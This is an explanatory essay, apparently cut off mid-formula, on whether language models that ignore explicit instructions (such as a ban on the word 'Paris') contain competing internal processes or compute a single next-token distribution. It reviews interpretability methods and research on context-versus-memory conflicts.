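# Do language models that override instructions contain competing processes, or only one next-token distribution?

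## What happens inside a language model when an instruction is overridden?

Instruction override is a failure in which a large language model produces a habitual or well-learned output instead of what the prompt explicitly asks for. In the opening example of *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a user asks for the capital of France and adds that the answer must not contain the word "Paris". The model answers "Paris", although "the city on the Seine" would satisfy the request.

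In other overrides, the prompt redefines a word, for example by saying that "hot" now means cold, but the model's answer still fits the ordinary meaning. In both cases, "override" describes only the outcome. Researchers disagree about whether some part of the network was promoting the requested answer but was outweighed.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Suppose for simplicity that "Paris" is a single token.

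Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. That complete set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start from the rule of probability that makes this enough to generate whole texts. The probability of a sequence of tokens t₁ to tₙ is a product of next-token probabilities:

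P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the running example, the important factor is the probability of "Paris" given the question, the ban and the markers that show where the answer begins. The ban is to the right of the bar, along with the rest of the prompt.

A short routine outside the network then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. The chosen token joins the text and the network runs again. As Lincroft and colleagues explain, each run produces one token and uses only the text and the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

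Because the next token is sampled, a user can infer very little from a single override about how probable the alternatives were. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.4, a user who sends the same prompt ten times will see it about four times, although the network does the same computation each time before the token is drawn.

The weights come from training, which has two main stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in an enormous body of text, where "Paris" very often follows "The capital of France is". Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and usually also on judgements about which of two responses is better. This second stage is why an assistant answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions. It ordinarily adjusts the weights that pretraining produced,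 without adding a separate unit for obeying instructions. Training might still have created something that works like such a unit, but finding out would require examining the model's internals.

### One pass through the network

Today's assistants mostly use an architecture called the transformer. The most common way of picturing it comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes something from it and adds the result:

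final vector = starting vector + everything the attention heads added + everything the feed-forward layers added

This running total is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes them as parallel processing streams. The stream does no computing itself. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

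Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each position, using only the current position and earlier ones. It then takes a weighted mixture of the information at those positions and adds a transformed version to the current position's stream. Separate learned parameters determine which positions a head draws on and what it copies from them.

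The model predicts the first word of the answer from the last position of the prompt. The vector at that position initially contains no information about France or the ban, so attention heads have to move that information there. One head might attend to "France" and another to "not". A third might attend to "Paris", since the word appears in the ban, and if that head copies earlier words, it would raise the score of the token the user has forbidden.

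Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. In a popular interpretation, which Ferrando and colleagues explain in detail, these layers are a kind of memory. Each unit responds to some pattern in the incoming vector by adding a particular vector of its own. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a rough division of labour in which attention moves and combines information while feed-forward layers often supply facts. This division is only a tendency, so it does not show that, in any particular prompt, the ban arrives through attention and "Paris" through the feed-forward layers.

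After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The number that comes out is the token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

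Adding the same amount to every logit changes none of the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the effect of changing a logit also depends on its starting point. Raising a token's logit by 2 increases its probability to about 1.5% if it starts at 0.2%, but to about 73% if it starts at 27%. A part of the network that lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2 could therefore change the answer or make no visible difference.

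### Four tools for looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its outputs, done by examining its weights and its activations, the values it computes during a run. Four of its tools are common in work on overrides.

The *logit lens* applies the model's last step early. A researcher takes the residual stream after a middle layer, compares it with the output vectors as if no layers remained, and gets a provisional next-token distribution. Doing this at every layer might show "Paris" rising to first place, or rising and then falling back. But a token that leads in a middle layer can disappear later, and information that the model goes on to use may never appear as a leading token. Barez and colleagues make the general point that decoding methods show what a representation contains, but not whether the model uses it. The logit lens also assumes that middle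 layers store a concept in the same direction as the output does, so layer 5 could hold information about Paris even if the lens doesn't show "Paris" there. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the method is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

*Direct logit attribution* uses the fact that the final vector is a sum. If the vector is a sum, so is each logit, and a researcher can work out how much any one component added to it:

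contribution of component c to token w = (output of c) · (output vector of w)

Suppose one head contributes +3 to the score of "Paris", the forbidden word, and another contributes −1. Calling these opposite signs competition would need a separate argument. The formula leaves out a rescaling step just before the output, which researchers usually handle by holding the scale fixed at its value for that run. A more serious limit is that the formula counts only direct contributions. If a head carries the ban to the last position and a later feed-forward layer then lowers "Paris", the formula attributes the drop to the feed-forward layer and may attribute none of it to the head. Logits also have no natural zero, so it is often more informative to compare two tokens by subtracting a component's contribution to, say, "The" from its contribution to "Paris".

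*Ablation* is a cruder method, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its output on some other prompt, and looks at what changes. If "Paris" becomes much less probable without a certain head, that head affected the answer, but it is harder to tell how. A single activation can carry the information that the text is in English, that the question is about a city and that a ban applies, and ablation removes all of it at once. Zeros may also put the network into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little until an ablation disables the usual ones and then take over part of their work, making an important component look less important than it was.

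*Activation patching* is a more controlled version of the same idea. The researcher runs the model on the question without the ban and saves the activations, then runs it on the question with the ban. A third run repeats the prompt with the ban but replaces one activation with its saved value. If "Paris" is more probable in the third run than in the second, the replaced activation was carrying some of the ban's effect.

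The results of patching depend on which two prompts are compared. If the saved activations come instead from a prompt that forbids "London", both prompts contain a ban, so the patch shows where the model represents which word is forbidden. It will not reveal components that respond to any ban, regardless of the word.

The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying activations from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the activations being replaced were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small imaginary circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce an output, disrupting them one at a time changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. If the output needs both, restoring them one at a time changes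 nothing, so neither looks sufficient.

Different metrics and different ways of corrupting the comparison prompt can also lead to different interpretations, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Even a clear result holds only for the kind of prompts compared. It locates a component with a strong causal effect, but Barez and colleagues warn that such a component may be a small part of the mechanism, by which they mean the organised set of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour.

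### Two accounts of the same "Paris"

On the competition view, separate processes inside the model push towards incompatible outputs, and the model overrides an instruction when the habitual process is stronger. Rana, for example, proposes that when a model is told not to use a word, training creates a "semantic pressure" towards the word and the ban creates a "constraint pressure" away from it.

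On the single-distribution view, the model outputs "Paris" because its one conditional distribution yields that word for the whole prompt, including the ban. This view holds that the model has no separate controller, meaning an internal state that varies with the instruction and sets which of several sources determines the output, so no controller was overridden.

Much of the vocabulary of the competition view comes from *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), a study of how models handle facts and statements that contradict them. Supporters of the competition view accept that the model produces a single distribution, since the architecture guarantees it. Defenders of the single-distribution view, who start from the product formula above, can accept that many components contributed to it. The two sides disagree about whether anything that happens before the output should be called a contest.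 The word "conflict" confuses the debate because people use it for at least four different things.

### What "conflict" can mean

The four senses are ordered from weak to strong by how much each requires of the model. A stronger sense does not always imply the weaker ones, and evidence for a weak sense may not support the next. Each experimental finding therefore has to be tested against all four.

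*Output conflict* exists when two incompatible continuations both receive substantial probability. For example, the model might give 50% to "Paris" and 45% to "The", the start of "The city on the Seine". Anyone who can see the next-token distribution can check for this without examining the network's internals. However, the criterion is very easy to meet. A model that continues "The coin came up" with "heads" or "tails" equally often is in output conflict, though this may only reflect the odds of a coin toss.

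*Component conflict* exists when parts of the network push the scores of two continuations in opposite directions, for example when one attention head raises the score of "Paris" relative to "The" and another lowers it. Direct logit attribution is the natural way to look for it. Component conflict can exist without showing in the output, because if the pushes towards "Paris" add up to far more than the pushes against it, "Paris" still gets nearly all the probability.

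*Process conflict* requires more. Two processes must compute incompatible answers, a researcher must be able to manipulate either without disturbing the other, and something must determine which answer the model uses. In the running example, one process would compute "Paris" from the question, and another would use the ban to compute a permitted answer or at least exclude "Paris". Attribution scores alone cannot establish process conflict because they do not show whether the contributions come from processes that can vary independently. Interventions such as patching might show this. Process conflict also need not be visible in the logits, since a controller could shut off one process in the middle layers, before its answer affected them.

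*Agent conflict* is the kind of conflict familiar from human life, as when the same person wants a cigarette and also wants to have given up smoking. Attributing agent conflict to a language model means claiming that the model itself, or the character it presents in conversation, has conflicting desires in this way. Having parts that work against each other is not enough, since one set of nerves widens the pupil and another narrows it without the person having conflicting desires.

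## Why think there is only one distribution and nothing to override?

The case against describing overrides as conflict starts from the definition of a language model. For Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, a language model is formally "simply a conditional distribution" over next tokens, given the text so far. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still introduces language models in much the same way. From this definition, the argument for the single-distribution view takes four steps:

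1. A language model is a function from a text to a next-token distribution.
2. An instruction is part of that text. It reaches the model as tokens, just as the question does.
3. Training changed the probabilities that the function returns. It did not add a supervisor to check the output against the instruction.
4. So when the model answers "Paris" in spite of the ban, "Paris" is simply a likely output for that text. Nothing tried to enforce the ban and lost.

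### What the bare model does

Much of this argument comes from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), which distinguishes the bare model from the chatbot that developers build around it. On Shanahan's account, someone who gives the bare model the text "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing, rather than who that person was. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer because those words are likely to follow.

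Instructions work the same way. A developer can turn a bare model into a chatbot by placing the user's question after a short script that introduces a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gives some sample exchanges. The script helps because such a transcript is likely to continue with a knowledgeable reply. By the same reasoning, a ban on "Paris" lowers the word's probability only as far as the model has learned that answers following such bans leave out the banned word.

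To illustrate the effect of training, Shanahan imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others revile. A bare model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity. After further training on the judgements of raters who prefer neutral language, it would continue with something like "well-known politician". Shanahan concludes that the result is still a model of the distribution of human language, only slightly skewed. Adding enough of the kind of text the raters like to the original training data would have had the same effect.

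Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object that this later training changes what the model is for. They compare the model to Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner until its maker started selling and improving it as a toy. Likewise, a model that developers have optimised for answering questions is a question answerer as well as a token predictor. But something can gain a new function without gaining a new part, so this objection doesn't refute the claim about supervisors.

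Their other objection is stronger. Suppose one model is good at baseball questions and another at baking advice. Both predict next tokens, so next-token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. The same problem applies to overrides, because when one ban works and another fails, the function has returned a likely token both times. The four steps fit both cases and give no reason to expect either outcome.

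*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) rejects the reading of Shanahan's earlier paper on which a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor. Shanahan still describes the bare model as a function from tokens to a distribution, but says the earlier paper was about when it is appropriate to use words such as "belief". These words suit a passive function badly, but become more appropriate as developers add conversation, vision and the ability to act. The earlier paper described intelligent tasks as "reduced to" next-token prediction, and Shanahan would now write "cast as". This is advice about wording, and it leaves open how many processes compute the distribution.

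*No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that training has optimised every part of the model to predict next tokens, which would seem to leave no part that could work against prediction. According to a comment under the post, prediction "doesn't conflict with masks, it enacts them", where masks are the characters that a model can play. When another commenter described several conflicting goals inside a model, a reply asked for mechanistic evidence, such as different circuits doing different planning. That request is fair, but the claim that there is only one process needs mechanistic evidence too.

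### Probable answers come more easily

The single-distribution view implies nothing about which instructions fail unless we add a claim about the probabilities themselves. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would do better when the right answer was probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly on tasks that a simple procedure can solve regardless of how likely the answer is.

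In one task the models had to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences, but only 13% when they were jumbles of unlikely words.

Some of the errors look a lot like overrides. The researchers took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with a grammatical but improbable one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Across these altered sentences, both models produced the expected word more often than the word in the cipher.

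McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a fixed input, the best output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and P(output) is how common that answer is in general. Suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly. It assigns the coded word a probability of 0.9 if the original was "owl" and 0.01 if the original was "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end the sentence, the model will rate "own" about 11 times as probable as "owl" (0.01 × 1,000 against 0.9 × 1). A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would assign 0 instead of 0.01, so "own" would have zero probability however common it was.

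The two factors in this formula, one for decoding and one for habits, need not be two processes in the model. McCoy and colleagues explain in a footnote that a model could behave this way without ever computing the two factors, because their analysis is at the "computational level". The neuroscientist David Marr used this term for the problem a system solves, as distinct from the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, also place *Embers* at the computational level and treat the algorithms as a separate question. When McCoy and colleagues write of a "conflict between next-word prediction and the task at hand", they mean a mismatch between what the model learned to do and what the user wants from it, which can exist without any conflict in the network.

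The effect persisted in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. On rare versions of familiar tasks, o1 did much better than its predecessors. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens to do so. *CipherBank* (2025), a decoding benchmark that covers both chat and reasoning models, found that models generally did better on familiar text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, than on text modelled on private data.

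The frequency of a habitual answer helps predict when it will displace the right one. This doesn't favor the single-distribution view, because the competition view leads to the same prediction. If a habit is a process inside the network, more training should make it a stronger competitor.

### Many ways to get 70/30

Suppose that, after the question and the ban, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% and "The" (the start of "The city on the Seine") the remaining 30%. This is clearly output conflict. It could come from any of these arrangements:

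| Arrangement | Process A ("Paris" / "The") | Process B ("Paris" / "The") | Weight of A / B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes, each certain | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 |
| Two processes, each unsure | 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 70 / 30 |
| One process | 70 / 30 | none | 100 / 0 | 70 / 30 |

In the "each unsure" row, the arithmetic is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Infinitely many other combinations also give 0.7, because there are three unknowns (the weight of A and each process's probability for "Paris") and only one number to match.

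The components of a transformer add to logits rather than average probabilities, but the same problem arises. A 70/30 split corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.85. One component could have contributed the whole gap, or one could have added 5 in favour of "Paris" while another subtracted 4.15.

Testing more prompts can rule out specific models of competing processes, but behaviour cannot establish or rule out competition in general. Suppose a researcher words the ban more forcefully and the probability of "Paris" drops to 40%. The two unsure processes in the table can't produce this result, because no weighted average of 90% and 50% is 40%. But competing processes could still explain it if the stronger wording changed the probabilities inside each one. A single process could also give 70% for one prompt and 40% for another.

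A user who sees only the chosen words may not discover the split even by repeating the same prompt. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, imagines a model that gives "Heads" a 51% probability and "Tails" 49% when asked to flip a coin. With greedy decoding, it answers "Heads" every time. A model that always breaks a ban might therefore be almost evenly split between breaking and obeying it.

### One function, different algorithms

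Defenders of the competition view can use this uncertainty to reply. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, and different algorithms can compute the same function. The fact that a model returns a single distribution therefore doesn't show how many processes produced it.

Engineers have in fact built predictors with two processes and one output. The pointer-generator network in *Get To The Point* (2017), a system for summarising articles, can either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) gives the formula in a simple form:

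P(word) = p × P_generate(word) + (1 − p) × P_copy(word)

The network recomputes p for each word from its current state, so p acts as a soft switch that can blend the two routes. If p were 0.3, the copying route were certain of "Paris" and the generating route were certain of "The", two certain processes would produce the 70/30 split. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) similarly mixed the predictions of an ordinary language model with those of a search through stored examples. Both systems are functions from text to a distribution. Looking up answers in an enormous table of either system's outputs would compute exactly the same function without a switch.

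People designed the separate routes in these systems, but training alone can also lead to different algorithms for one task, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. One network represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles, which required multiplying the inputs. Another, which lacked the usual form of attention, found the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and identified the "pizza slice" containing it.

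The two do not match perfectly, because the pizza network's scores for correct answers are lower when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. So the example shows two algorithms for the same task, but not for an identical distribution. The pizza network also used several circles in parallel, each prone to errors on different pairs of numbers. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. Training for a single objective had produced several imperfect versions of an algorithm that compensated for one another's errors. This helps the competition view, since it weakens the argument from *No, really, it predicts next tokens*. Parts can all serve the same objective and still favour different answers on a given input.

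Scott Alexander makes a related point about full-sized models in the essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Next-token prediction shaped the model, much as survival and reproduction shaped human beings, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander's example is how Anthropic's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction, but Claude does it by representing quantities such as the current character count as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and comparing them by rotating the curves. Alexander is answering people who deny that AI thinks, and the essay is not about conflict. Still, if next-token prediction is the model's task, that does not establish how many processes carry it out.

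However, counting processes is harder than the clock and pizza examples suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a rule for identifying a number from its remainders, so at that level of description they share one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a tiny network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested just two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the same network. Looking inside a model may therefore also fail to settle how many processes it contains, unless researchers first agree on what counts as one.

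### A strong thesis and a weak one

The four-step argument can seem to support two conclusions. The strong thesis is that the model has no distinct internal processes that could favour different answers. The weak thesis is only that it has no inner supervisor, meaning a controller that enforces the instruction and would have to be overridden for the model to give the habitual answer.

The strong thesis fails because a pointer-generator network is also a function that takes the instruction as part of its input, yet it has two routes and a switch. An ordinary transformer might still have no separate processes for the context answer and the memory answer, but someone would have to examine it to show this.

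The weak thesis is better supported because it also rests on the fact that training does not normally install anything to enforce instructions. Many algorithms can compute the same function, but that gives no reason to think the model's algorithm includes a supervisor. So when a model answers "Paris" despite a ban, the answer alone is no evidence that any process in the model was working against it.

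But training can create structures that nobody built in, as Andreas shows in a small experiment. He generated 10,000 short documents from three imaginary types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets. He then trained a small network to predict the text, without labels for author type. A linear model could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through a document. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type documents, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

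Andreas trained the network only to predict text, yet it acquired a state that determined whose beliefs it expressed. That state is close to a controller, although it tracked an author and not an instruction. The weak thesis is therefore a reasonable default, but researchers could overturn it by finding a controller that switches the model from the memory answer to the context answer when they change it directly.

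## Are there separate components for following the context and for recalling memory?

Most of the internal evidence on this question comes from prompts that contain a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same fact. Here London is the context answer and Warsaw is the memory answer. Researchers know both answers in advance, so they can follow their scores through the network. If a model has separate components for copying from the prompt and for recalling facts, those components should raise the scores of different answers.

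These prompts are an imperfect proxy for instruction override because many contain no instruction about which source the model should use. A model that answers "Warsaw" may be correcting a mistake.

### Telling a model which source to use

Two recent studies of behaviour do include an instruction. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified the beliefs of six models by keeping only the answers that stayed the same across several wordings of a question. They then gave each model passages that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a model that believed a boulder had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed the grooves to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

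When told to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the widest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and answer from memory, also failed often. With that instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. Stronger wording changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

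In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) told five models to use only the document, and they gave its false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they still gave the false answer in 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek V3) of cases. The document was a single sentence that stated the answer outright. Sun and colleagues used whole passages and four answer options, which may explain why their models followed the text less reliably.

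So models can answer from memory when told to use the context, and from the context when told to use memory. Neither study looked inside the models, so the figures fit both competing processes and a single next-token distribution.

### Reversing a single head

Researchers first looked for these components in much smaller models. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired every country with every wrong capital to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters (weights), gave the context answer to 26% of them and the memory answer to 43%. It was more likely to give the memory answer when the country appeared often in its training data.

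The researchers then used direct logit attribution to compare how much each of the model's 384 attention heads added to the two cities' scores. Some heads consistently favoured the memorised capital, and others favoured the city in the prompt. To test a head's influence, they multiplied the values it copies by a constant. The most effective change was multiplying the values from one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7. Across the full set of prompts, context answers rose to 86.2%, memory answers fell to 4%, and the effect of the country's frequency disappeared.

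A multiplier of −0.7 reverses the head's effect instead of removing it, as a multiplier of 0 would, so a head that had added 1 to Warsaw's lead over London now subtracts 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that the head can change the answer, but not that the memory answer normally wins because of it. Strengthening heads had a much smaller effect. Strengthening this one raised memory answers only to about 50%, and strengthening a context head raised context answers by 12 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough to recall a memorised fact, because earlier work had located stored facts in the feed-forward layers.

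The head's function was also narrower than recalling memory in general. Yu and colleagues examined its weights and found that it mainly promoted geography-related words. When they applied the same change to CounterFact, a collection of facts on many subjects, the model gave fewer context answers, fewer memory answers, and more answers that were neither.

### Memory answers that win by subtraction

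*Competition of Mechanisms* tested a wider range of facts in an even smaller model, GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Across 10,000 such prompts, the model ranked the context answer ("Google") above the memory answer ("Apple") 96% of the time.

Several heads in the later layers pushed strongly towards the context answer. Two others, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, supplied about 70% of the attention heads' opposition to it. These two attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score by about 1.1 each, a behaviour researchers call copy suppression. They had no particular effect on "Apple", whose score they might have been expected to raise by attending to "iPhone".

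As an invented example, suppose the rest of the network gives "Google" a logit of 15 and "Apple" 14. If the two heads together subtract 2.2 from "Google", its logit falls to 12.8 and the model gives the memory answer, "Apple". The heads contribute no information about who makes the iPhone, so if the runner-up had been "Samsung", the same subtraction would have made the model answer "Samsung".

The researchers confirmed that the two heads affect the output. When they multiplied each head's attention from the last position to the context answer by five, changing two of 33,264 attention values, the share of prompts on which the memory answer scored higher rose from 4% to 50%. Ablating both heads cut that share from 4.13% to 0.65%. In Pythia-6.9b, changing three attention values raised it from 30% to 50%.

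This makes "memory head" an ambiguous term. Yu and colleagues' head promotes geographical words, while the heads in GPT-2 small suppress a word that is already in the prompt. Both count as favouring memory because the usual measure is the difference between two words' scores, which changes in the same direction whether a head raises the score of "Apple" or lowers that of "Google".

### Two routes to the last position

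*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) developed the account that later studies have mostly tested. In this account, memory heads recall an answer from what the model learned in training, context heads retrieve one from the prompt, and the conflict arises in the later layers, where their outputs combine.

Their best evidence came from blocking attention. In GPT-2 XL, they prevented the last position from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, over a few layers at once. One prompt stated that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital. In the early and middle layers, the last position needed information from the question. In later layers, when the model gave the memory answer, blocking attention to the false capital made the memory answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made it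 less probable. The last position seemed to get "Rome" from the word "Rome" and "Paris" from the word "France".

Jin and colleagues then located the heads responsible using path patching, a form of activation patching that follows a component's effect along a chosen route through the network. Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

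These results come closer to showing two processes, because they suggest that researchers can interrupt one source and leave the other working. But another of their experiments shows that it is hard to tell from an answer which source the model used. When the prompt contained both the true statement and the false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. In those cases, the last position copied the capital from the true statement instead of drawing it from the country's name, so the answer "Paris" came from the context even though the model had also memorised it.

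### The replication

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the "Redefine" experiments and found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the original study's 10,000 prompts, although the study was supposed to include only facts the model could recall. After they filtered the prompts, the main results held in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9b, including the finding that the opposing heads work by suppressing the context answer.

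These findings held much less well in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. The replicators found one head that strongly favoured the context answer, but support for the memory answer was small and spread over many heads. Switching off the context head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the memory answer, raised the share of memory answers only from 15% to 22%. Newer models may spread these functions over more heads. The method may also have missed the important heads, since about half of the final score of both answers appeared suddenly in the last layer, which the replicators could not explain.

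The results also depended on wording. In the original prompts, the second sentence repeats the first almost word for word, which encourages copying. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced it with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small's memory answers rose from 5% to about 50%, without any change to the heads. When they also strengthened the two suppressing heads, memory answers made up 94% of the responses that gave either the memory answer or the copied one. However, over 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts now produced neither, as one would expect if the heads weaken the copied word without supplying a replacement.

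GPT-2 small does not seem to have treated "Redefine" as an instruction. Replacing it with "Fact Check", which should encourage the true answer, lowered the share of memory answers from 5.0% to 3.4%.

The subject of the prompt also mattered because, with some subjects, the model could copy the supposed memory answer from the prompt. More than half of the original prompts concerned vehicles, computers or electronics. Nearly all of these were about which company made a product, and the product's name usually began with the company's, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Strengthening the two heads made memory answers more common than context answers in those categories and in one other, internet and telecoms. In every other category, context answers remained more common.

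### Heads that change sides

The same head can support different sources on different prompts, which is a further problem for Jin and colleagues' account. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared prompts containing a single false sentence with prompts containing a persuasive false paragraph. They measured how ablating each head changed the probability of the two answers, mainly in Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google.

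Li and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the context answer after a false sentence. By that test, the top four all supported the memory answer. After a false paragraph, two of the four supported the context answer instead. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the context answer's probability by 13 percentage points after the false sentence but lowered it by 17 points after the false paragraph. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry information from both context and memory, and that a head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers.

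This also explains why changes that each help can work badly together. With a false paragraph, Gemma gave the memory answer a probability of only 0.03. Intervening on the best component raised it to 0.12 and on the best three to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Altering an early component changes the input to later ones, which may then no longer do what they did when the researchers tested them alone.

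Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to get around this. It uses only four examples to select a few heads whose adjustment helps, or at least does no harm, in every type of conflict. It runs the model once unmodified and saves those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads. Because the copies come from the unmodified run, adjusting one head cannot distort the output used to adjust the next.

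The researchers tested it on six kinds of fact, including capitals, authors and company founders. The table gives the average percentage of correct memory answers when the prompt contained a false sentence or a false paragraph. "Run once" is the same method without the saved outputs.

| Method | Gemma, sentence | Gemma, paragraph | Llama 2, sentence | Llama 2, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.3 | 0.2 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
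| Instruction to answer from memory | 29.6 | 10.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Removing heads, as in Jin and colleagues | 41.1 | 42.4 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Run once | 59.4 | 52.7 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Run twice | 75.3 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

The second row shows that the instruction usually failed, with Gemma answering correctly only 10.5% of the time when given a false paragraph and explicitly told to use memory. The rows below show that the memorised fact was still available, because JuICE raised this to 73.4% by amplifying or damping a few heads. That is close to the 78.1% Gemma scored with no false statement in the prompt. JuICE also worked in the opposite direction, raising Gemma's average score on tasks that required the context answer from 45.0% to 66.2%.

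### How one head can serve both sources

Li and colleagues also built a mathematical model to show why such heads might exist. The model is a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, and it has two tasks. One is to recall a stored fact about a subject, such as the capital of China. The other is to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. One set of weights can do both tasks perfectly, and in a simplified version of the model, ordinary training produces a second-layer head that handles both.

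A conflict arises when a prompt contains the cues for both tasks. The second head then attends to two places at once, the word to be copied and the subject of the stored fact. Its output favours the memory answer if

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

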